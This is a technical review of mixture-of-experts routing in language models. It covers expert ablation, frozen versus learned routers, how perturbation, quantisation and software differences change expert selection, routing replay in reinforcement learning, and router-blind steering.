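Researchers often assume that the experts a model uses most matter most, especially when deciding which to delete to make the model smaller. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested this in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked the experts active at a token by a usage statistic, then measured how much worse the model predicted the next token after removing the highest-ranked one and after removing the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic identifies important experts, removing the highest-ranked one should worsen the prediction more.

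They tried four statistics, including how often the layer selects an expert and its average weight, at five layers of each model. None of the 60 combinations gave a reliable positive difference after correction for multiple tests. With 200 tokens per combination, the experiment could have missed small effects. An expert's weight on the particular token predicted the damage only in OLMoE's last layer, where the effect was small (0.23 standard deviations).

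One reason is that a single layer often runs more experts than it needs. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight running experts from one early or middle layer of OLMoE, the average loss rose by less than 0.083, which makes the correct next token at most about 8% less likely. Doing the same in the last layer raised the loss by 0.431, which makes the correct token about 35% less likely. A routing choice in the middle of the network can therefore carry a lot of information about a token while having little effect on the output by itself.

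Comparing how often experts run on different tasks can still help locate useful ones. Bandarkar and colleagues identified experts that ran much more often on English mathematics or medical text than on general text, then promoted those in the middle layers while three models answered questions in other languages. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and 0.7 to 1.0 in medicine. Promoting experts outside the middle layers lowered accuracy. The gains required settings chosen separately for each model, but they are evidence that these experts contribute to the task.

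Single experts can also have clear effects in the small model with 1,024 experts per layer described in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*. Blocking one expert associated with places lowered the probability of place words by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But the layer rarely selects any given expert, so blocking a random one usually changes nothing. A better control would block another expert that the layer had selected.

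### Different routers, similar quality

If the information a router uses were essential, replacing the router with an arbitrary rule should make the model much worse. Three studies trained models with frozen random routers and compared their perplexity with that of models with learned routers. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better.

*Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) used a model of GPT-2 size. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) used even smaller models, which mostly chose experts by the angle between vectors. The comparison by Gu and colleagues used the largest model of the three.

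| Study | Total parameters | Experts per layer | Learned router | Frozen random router | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 295 million | 4 | 22.63 | 22.69 | 0.2% |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 76–84 million | 1,024 | 33.93 | 35.03 | 3% |
| Gu and colleagues | 900 million | 16 | 12.91 | 16.14 | 25% |

Learning made almost no difference in the first study but a large difference in the third. Model size may be the reason, though the models also differ in their number of experts and layers.

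Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared five learned routing arrangements, some of which routed each token several times within a layer. Across 15 training runs, perplexity stayed between 33.93 and 34.72. A standard linear router did better, at 32.76, mostly because it had five times as many routing parameters. Even a fixed rule that used only the token's position reached 36.04.

These small gaps are weaker evidence than they look. An ordinary network without experts, using the same computation per token, reached 34.49, only 0.56 worse than the best of the five arrangements. In a model that gains so little from its experts, the choice between them can't matter much. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that their result holds for models with billions of parameters.

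Consistent routing seems to matter more than learned routing, at least in small models. When Fan and colleagues drew a new random router at every training step, perplexity rose to 26.88, worse than the 24.39 for an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters. With a frozen router, each expert keeps receiving similar vectors and can adapt to them. Two models of similar quality could therefore use quite different information to route.

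A trained model's experts are not interchangeable. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the experts within every layer of a trained model, perplexity rose to about 54 times its normal value. The paper prints the increase as 5.328%, but its comparison with a second model implies 5,328%. Removing most of OLMoE's active experts did much less damage, but that test changed only one layer at a time and kept one of the experts the router had chosen.

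## How stable routing is under rewording, prompt changes and perturbation

Athmaram and colleagues needed a large bias to force tokens onto a chosen path, but a much smaller perturbation would change many of a router's choices. We can calculate its size from the router's weights.

### The smallest change that flips a choice

Suppose a layer selects expert i but not expert j. Adding a vector δ to the hidden vector changes the gap between their logits to

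zᵢ − zⱼ + (wᵢ − wⱼ) · δ

The dot product can't be lower than −‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ · ‖δ‖, and it reaches that value when δ points directly against wᵢ − wⱼ. So to bring the two experts level, δ needs a length of at least

d = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

In the toy layer, expert 3's logit is 0.2 higher than expert 2's. The difference between their weight vectors is (0.5, −0.8, 0), which has a length of 0.943, so d is 0.2/0.943, or about 0.21. The hidden vector (2, 1, 3) has a length of 3.74, so a change of less than 6% of its length is enough to change the selection. Moving it to about (1.89, 1.18, 3) gives both experts a logit of 1.18, and any further step in that direction selects expert 2. The condition from Labzin and colleagues guaranteed the same selection only for changes up to 0.09, because it allows for the worst case in each logit separately.

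For a whole layer, the flip distance is the smallest d over all pairs of one selected and one rejected expert. The pair with the smallest logit gap isn't always the easiest to swap. If two experts have nearly the same weight vector, almost any change to h moves both logits by about the same amount, so reversing their order takes a large change to h.

Random changes are much less efficient, because only the part of δ along wᵢ − wⱼ affects the gap. In D dimensions, a random vector of length r has a typical component of r/√D along any given direction. For OLMoE, with 2,048 dimensions, random noise must be about 45d long before its typical component along wᵢ − wⱼ equals d.

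This affects how we should interpret the noise test in Li and Wicker's *Variational Routing* (2026). They added random noise to the token vectors of Granite-MoE-3B just before attention, one layer at a time so the effects couldn't build up. The noise in each entry had a standard deviation of γ times the average length of the vectors, with γ between 0.001 and 0.05. Expert selection became much less stable once γ reached about 0.005.

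γ sets the noise in each entry as a fraction of the vector's length, so the total noise can be large even though Li and Wicker call it negligible. With about 1,500 entries, a γ of 0.005 gives noise with a total length of 0.005 × √1,500, or about a fifth of the vector's length. At 0.05 the noise is nearly twice as long as the vector. Along any single direction, though, the noise at 0.005 is only 0.5% of the vector's length. If noise that small changes many selections, the chosen and rejected experts must often have close scores, unless attention amplifies the noise before it reaches the router. A router that Li and Wicker trained to represent uncertainty about its scores was 38% more stable.

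### Why near-ties are common

The more experts a layer has, the closer together their logits tend to be at the cutoff. If the logits for a token were independent draws from a normal distribution, the average gap between the last selected expert and the first rejected one would be about 0.38 standard deviations in Mixtral, 0.15 in gpt-oss-20b, 0.09 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 0.08 in OLMoE and 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

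Gaps much smaller than the average are common, because their distribution is roughly exponential. An error that shifts the gap by 0.01 standard deviations in a random direction would change the selected set for about 7% of tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 1% in Mixtral. These figures are rough estimates, since real logits aren't independent draws. Errors of this size do occur in practice.

### Different software, different experts

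Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Two programs that implement the same model may add numbers in different orders and so produce slightly different logits.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the experts selected when the same model processes the same text in two different programs. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems using SGLang, a program for running models, then passed the same text through Megatron, a program for training them. The weights and tokens were identical, but the selected experts differed in about 10% of cases, counting each token at each layer as one case. For 94% of tokens,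 the selection differed in at least one of the 48 layers. If each case had an independent 10% chance of differing, more than 99% of tokens would be affected, so the differences must be somewhat concentrated in certain tokens.

These differences cause problems in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored answers. Developers often generate the answers with one program and update the model's weights with another, so an update can change experts that did not help produce the answer. Ma and colleagues address this with routing replay, which records the experts selected during generation and reuses them during training. The training program still computes the weights on their outputs from its own logits.

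Replay also provides a causal test of how much the changed selections matter. It reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two programs' token probabilities from 0.0015 to 0.00075, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a model without experts. This reduction removes nearly 90% of the difference between the two models, so changed selections probably caused most of the extra mismatch. *Relax* (2026) reports a smaller benefit for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where replay reduced the mismatch between log-probabilities by about 38%.

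Recorded expert selections go out of date when training changes the model, so *PR2* (2026) predicts the updated selections. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a production training system that uses replay, says replay should have only a limited effect when generation and training run at the same time, because the mismatch between them then has many other causes.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, argue that replay also biases training, since experts that the current router would select get no update from that token. They let the router choose freely but discard the responses whose routing has changed most. Their score for a response is

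D = (1/L) · Σₗ ½ Σₑ |uₗₑ − u′ₗₑ|

where L is the number of layers, and uₗₑ and u′ₗₑ are expert e's share of the selections in layer l during generation and training. In training that used answers from older versions of the model, discarding the 8% with the highest scores among responses of similar length, combined with a correction for token probabilities, raised the average best score on two mathematics competitions by 4.5 points over replay.

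Changes that cancel out don't affect the score. If one token moves from expert 1 to expert 2 and another moves the opposite way, D stays at zero. A high score in a long response therefore indicates a systematic shift in expert use, since changes caused by scattered near-ties would mostly cancel out.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding changes the logits more than a change of software does. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the experts that three models selected on 100 exam-style prompts before and after quantisation.

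| Model | Experts (k) | Experts changed per token, 8-bit | Experts changed per token, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 (6) | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| OLMoE | 64 (8) | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 (8) | 0.32 | 0.80 |

The ranking matches the estimated gaps above, though DeepSeek-V2-Lite may also have changed less because its router kept its original precision. In OLMoE, nearly all the changes were swaps between the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts, and the top few experts almost never changed. Repeated runs at the same precision selected the same experts.

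Sakthivel and colleagues then left OLMoE's routers at full precision and quantised everything else to 4 bits. This reduced the measured change in routing by only a fifth, so most of the change came from errors in the hidden vectors reaching the routers rather than in the routers' own weights.

To find out whether the swaps harmed the model, Sakthivel and colleagues ran the full-precision OLMoE with the experts that the 4-bit version had selected. The average loss rose by 0.0023, compared with 0.0866 for the 4-bit model, so the swaps alone reproduced only 2.7% of the damage. They conclude that experts are substitutable, because the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts do nearly the same thing for the token. Even if that is right, it applies only to experts near the cutoff, since Gu and colleagues did enormous damage when they shuffled all the experts in every layer.

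Another possible explanation for the small loss is that a layer's combined output can stay similar even when some of the selected experts change. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examined models made by combining the weights of several others, which changes some routing choices. The outputs of the experts that entered and left a selection were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.10, but the layer's combined outputs under the two selections had a similarity of 0.90 to 0.98.

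Most of that similarity could come from the experts that weren't replaced. If eight experts have equal weights and perpendicular outputs of equal length, replacing one of them leaves a cosine similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. The similarity would be even higher if the replaced expert had a low weight. But the similarity was 0.11 to 0.15 higher for the actual selections than for random ones with the same number of shared experts and the same weights, so overlap doesn't explain all of it.

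Other work finds that preserving the selection matters more. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that keeping the original expert selections significantly improved 3-bit versions of Mixtral and an early DeepSeek model, and that the full-precision models did clearly worse when they used the 3-bit selections. Three-bit rounding causes larger errors than 4-bit, so it may change the selection of experts with more weight, not just those near the cutoff. *Value-and-Structure Alignment for Routing-Consistent Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also obtained better models by training the quantised version to keep the original order of experts around the cutoff. But more stable routing doesn't always improve predictions. When Sakthivel and colleagues protected OLMoE's routers, the selections became more stable but the loss got slightly worse.

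### Why expert use over a whole text stays steady

Scattered swaps largely cancel out when we add up expert use over many tokens. Suppose OLMoE selects an expert for 125 of the 1,000 tokens in a text. Four-bit quantisation changes 6.6% of selections, so the expert loses about eight tokens and gains about eight others. If the swaps are independent, the net change has a standard deviation of about √16, or 4 tokens. The expert's 12.5% share therefore shifts by about 0.4 percentage points, which is less than it would typically vary by chance between two texts of this length.

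The swaps cancel only if they are equally likely in both directions. Rounding one expert's weight vector could raise that expert's logit for every token, and a longer text wouldn't average that out.

*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) measures how stable expert selection is over whole collections of text. For each layer, the method scores the experts over a collection and keeps the top eight. At least 91.7% of these experts stayed the same when the collection was cut to as little as a quarter of its original size or doubled, or when the texts were half or twice as long. Changing the domain replaced 22% to 30% of them, even though the collections had the same number of tokens and the same mix of text lengths. Expert use over a collection is therefore steady enough to show differences in content.

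Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing varies more from token to token than hidden vectors do. They had considered using only the last token to compare languages, but because of this variation they averaged the routing weights over whole passages.

### Translation and rewording

The word-sense tests by Olson and colleagues kept a word the same and changed its context, so they don't show how routing responds to paraphrasing, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. No published study seems to have measured whether paraphrases in the same language share more experts than expected by chance. Such a study would also need to compare paraphrases with sentence pairs that share as many words but differ in meaning, because paraphrases usually repeat many of the same words.

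Translation changes more of the words than rewording does. *RA-MoE* (2026) took a set of school mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish and identified eight "task experts" in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite separately for each language. The table gives averages over selected middle layers.

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Approximate number in common, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese | 0.42 | 4.7 |
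| English and Spanish | 0.41 | 4.6 |
| Chinese and Spanish | 0.55 | 5.7 |
| English mathematics and English MMLU questions | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Random choice | 0.07 | 1.0 |

Changing the language replaced about three of the eight task experts, while changing the task replaced about seven. This agrees with Bandarkar and colleagues and with Chen and colleagues, who found that middle layers route translations similarly. But math problems keep their digits and many of their symbols in translation, so even a router that responded only to tokens would choose some of the same experts. Repeating the test on problems with all numbers written as words would reduce this effect.

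Mixed-language questions partly separate grammar from vocabulary. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked the same factual question in English, in another language and in two mixed forms. One form put foreign words into an English sentence, as in "Who wrote 오만과 편견?", where the Korean means *Pride and Prejudice*. The other put English words into a foreign sentence.

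In the mixture-of-experts models tested, expert use leaned towards the language that supplied the grammar, but that language usually supplied more of the words too. English made up about 59% of the tokens when it supplied the grammar and 40% when the other language did. In a check limited to questions with a balanced mix of the two languages, the hidden vectors still differed between the two forms, but both models in that check were ordinary ones without routers. The study also found that the language of the words determined which language the hidden vectors leaned towards, while the grammar affected only how far they leaned. The routing result is therefore weak evidence that routers respond to grammar itself.

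### Changed instructions

*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared the routing of coding and translation requests with that of versions reworded so that the model would decline them. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between original and reworded requests was only 0.035 and 0.010 for the two tasks, much smaller than the divergence between coding and translation requests. In another test, pairs of requests with the same topic and structure but different intent had a divergence of 0.10, compared with 0.23 to 0.24 for random pairs.

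Zhang and colleagues conclude that routing mainly follows the meaning of the request rather than the behaviour it calls for. Vocabulary could explain the result, because a coding request and its reworded version share most of their words. Also, an added instruction can't affect the routing of the request's own tokens if it comes after the request. A stronger test would place the instruction first and compare only the tokens that follow it.

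In another test, the request stayed the same and only the answer changed. Routing was more similar between opposite answers to the same request than between answers of the same kind to different requests. This again suggests that subject affects routing more than behaviour does, although some of the similarity could come from answers repeating the request's words.

### Different solutions to the same problem

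If routing closely followed the content of a problem, different correct solutions to it should use similar experts. Wang and colleagues tested this with solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 math competition problems. Expert numbers aren't comparable between models, so they presumably ran all the solutions through the same model for each comparison. They averaged the results over three mixture-of-experts models.

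For each layer, one study identified the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of a solution's selections, then calculated the Jaccard similarity between the sets for two solutions. The similarity was about 60% for different models' solutions to the same problem, about the same for one model's solutions to different problems, and much higher for one model's repeated solutions to the same problem.

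The 60% is hard to interpret by itself because its chance level depends on the size of the sets. If each set contains a random fraction f of the experts, the expected similarity is about

f² / (2f − f²) = f / (2 − f)

Unrelated solutions would have a similarity of 33% if half the experts are needed to reach 80% of selections, and 60% if three quarters are needed. If all experts were used equally, 80% of them would be needed, and the similarity would be about 67%. A similarity of 60% could therefore reflect substantial agreement or none.

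Comparing the groups is more informative because the sets are probably of similar size in each. Changing the author of a solution altered expert use about as much as changing the problem. Models have their own habits of phrasing and layout, which would easily affect a router that responded mostly to tokens. But all the problems came from one mathematics competition, so even different problems had much in common. We can't infer that changing the author would matter as much as changing the subject from mathematics to history.

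### From the prompt to the answer

Wang and colleagues also compared expert use in Ling-mini while it read a prompt and while it answered, using three pairs of prompts. One pair asked about different concepts in the same style, another asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and the third asked for solutions to competition problems in different languages.

Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. While it generated the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others. Wang and colleagues conclude that routing on the prompt doesn't predict routing during generation.

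The test had little chance of finding a relationship because it used only three pairs, with almost the same prompt similarity in each. A larger set of prompts with varying similarity might reveal one. The result does show that recording expert use on the prompt alone can miss large differences later. Such differences are expected when the answers are in different languages, since nearly all their tokens differ. In gpt-oss-20b, recording only the prompt can also miss differences because the last layers use similar experts even for prompts on unrelated subjects.

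### Shuffled and reversed text

Routers are less confident on shuffled or reversed text. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because training aligns the router's weights with the directions along which hidden vectors vary for ordinary text, and the hidden vectors for scrambled text lie less in those directions. They confirmed this weaker alignment for reversed text.

Lower confidence doesn't necessarily change which experts the router selects, but it can make the selection easier to change. If scrambling shrank the visible part of the toy vector by 20%, the layer would still select experts 1 and 3, but the gap between experts 3 and 2 would shrink from 0.2 to 0.16 and the flip distance from 0.21 to 0.17. Routing may therefore be more sensitive to rounding errors on scrambled text than on ordinary text. One could check this by comparing how many selections quantisation changes in each.

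### Changes that the router cannot detect

Researchers have altered models' behaviour, including whether they refuse requests, by changing which experts run. Zhang and colleagues instead developed RARE to change a model's output without changing its routing.

Steering adds a vector to the hidden vector to push the model towards some behaviour, but this can accidentally change which experts the router chooses. Adding (0, 0.4, 2) to the toy layer's hidden vector raises expert 2's logit to 1.4 and expert 3's to only 1.28, so expert 2 replaces expert 3. RARE first removes the steering vector's router-visible component. In the example, this leaves (0, 0, 2), which changes no logit.

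The change can still affect later routers, because attention and the experts process it before it reaches them. Zhang and colleagues therefore run the model once without steering and store the router's input h⁰ at certain later layers. In the steered run, they replace the input h′ at those layers with

h⁰ + (I − VVᵀ)(h′ − h⁰)

Here I − VVᵀ projects a vector onto its router-blind component. The replacement restores the original logits without undoing the rest of the change.

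Averaged over six models, steering of this kind raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%. On CounterFact, which tests whether an edit makes a model prefer a new statement to the original fact, the success rate rose from 16.8% to 96.3%. Changing the part of the input that the router does not read can therefore lead to very different answers from the same experts.

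Since most directions are blind, it isn't surprising that they contain enough information for this.

These results don't show that routers ignore truthfulness. If true and false statements also differed along directions visible to the router, RARE would remove that difference before it could affect the routing. A direct test would measure how much of the steering vector's squared length the projection removes. A random vector in Qwen3-30B-A3B would lose about 6%, so a substantially larger loss would mean the router's directions contain more than a random share of the difference between true and false statements. Running the removed part through the router would then show whether it is large enough to change the layer's choice of experts.
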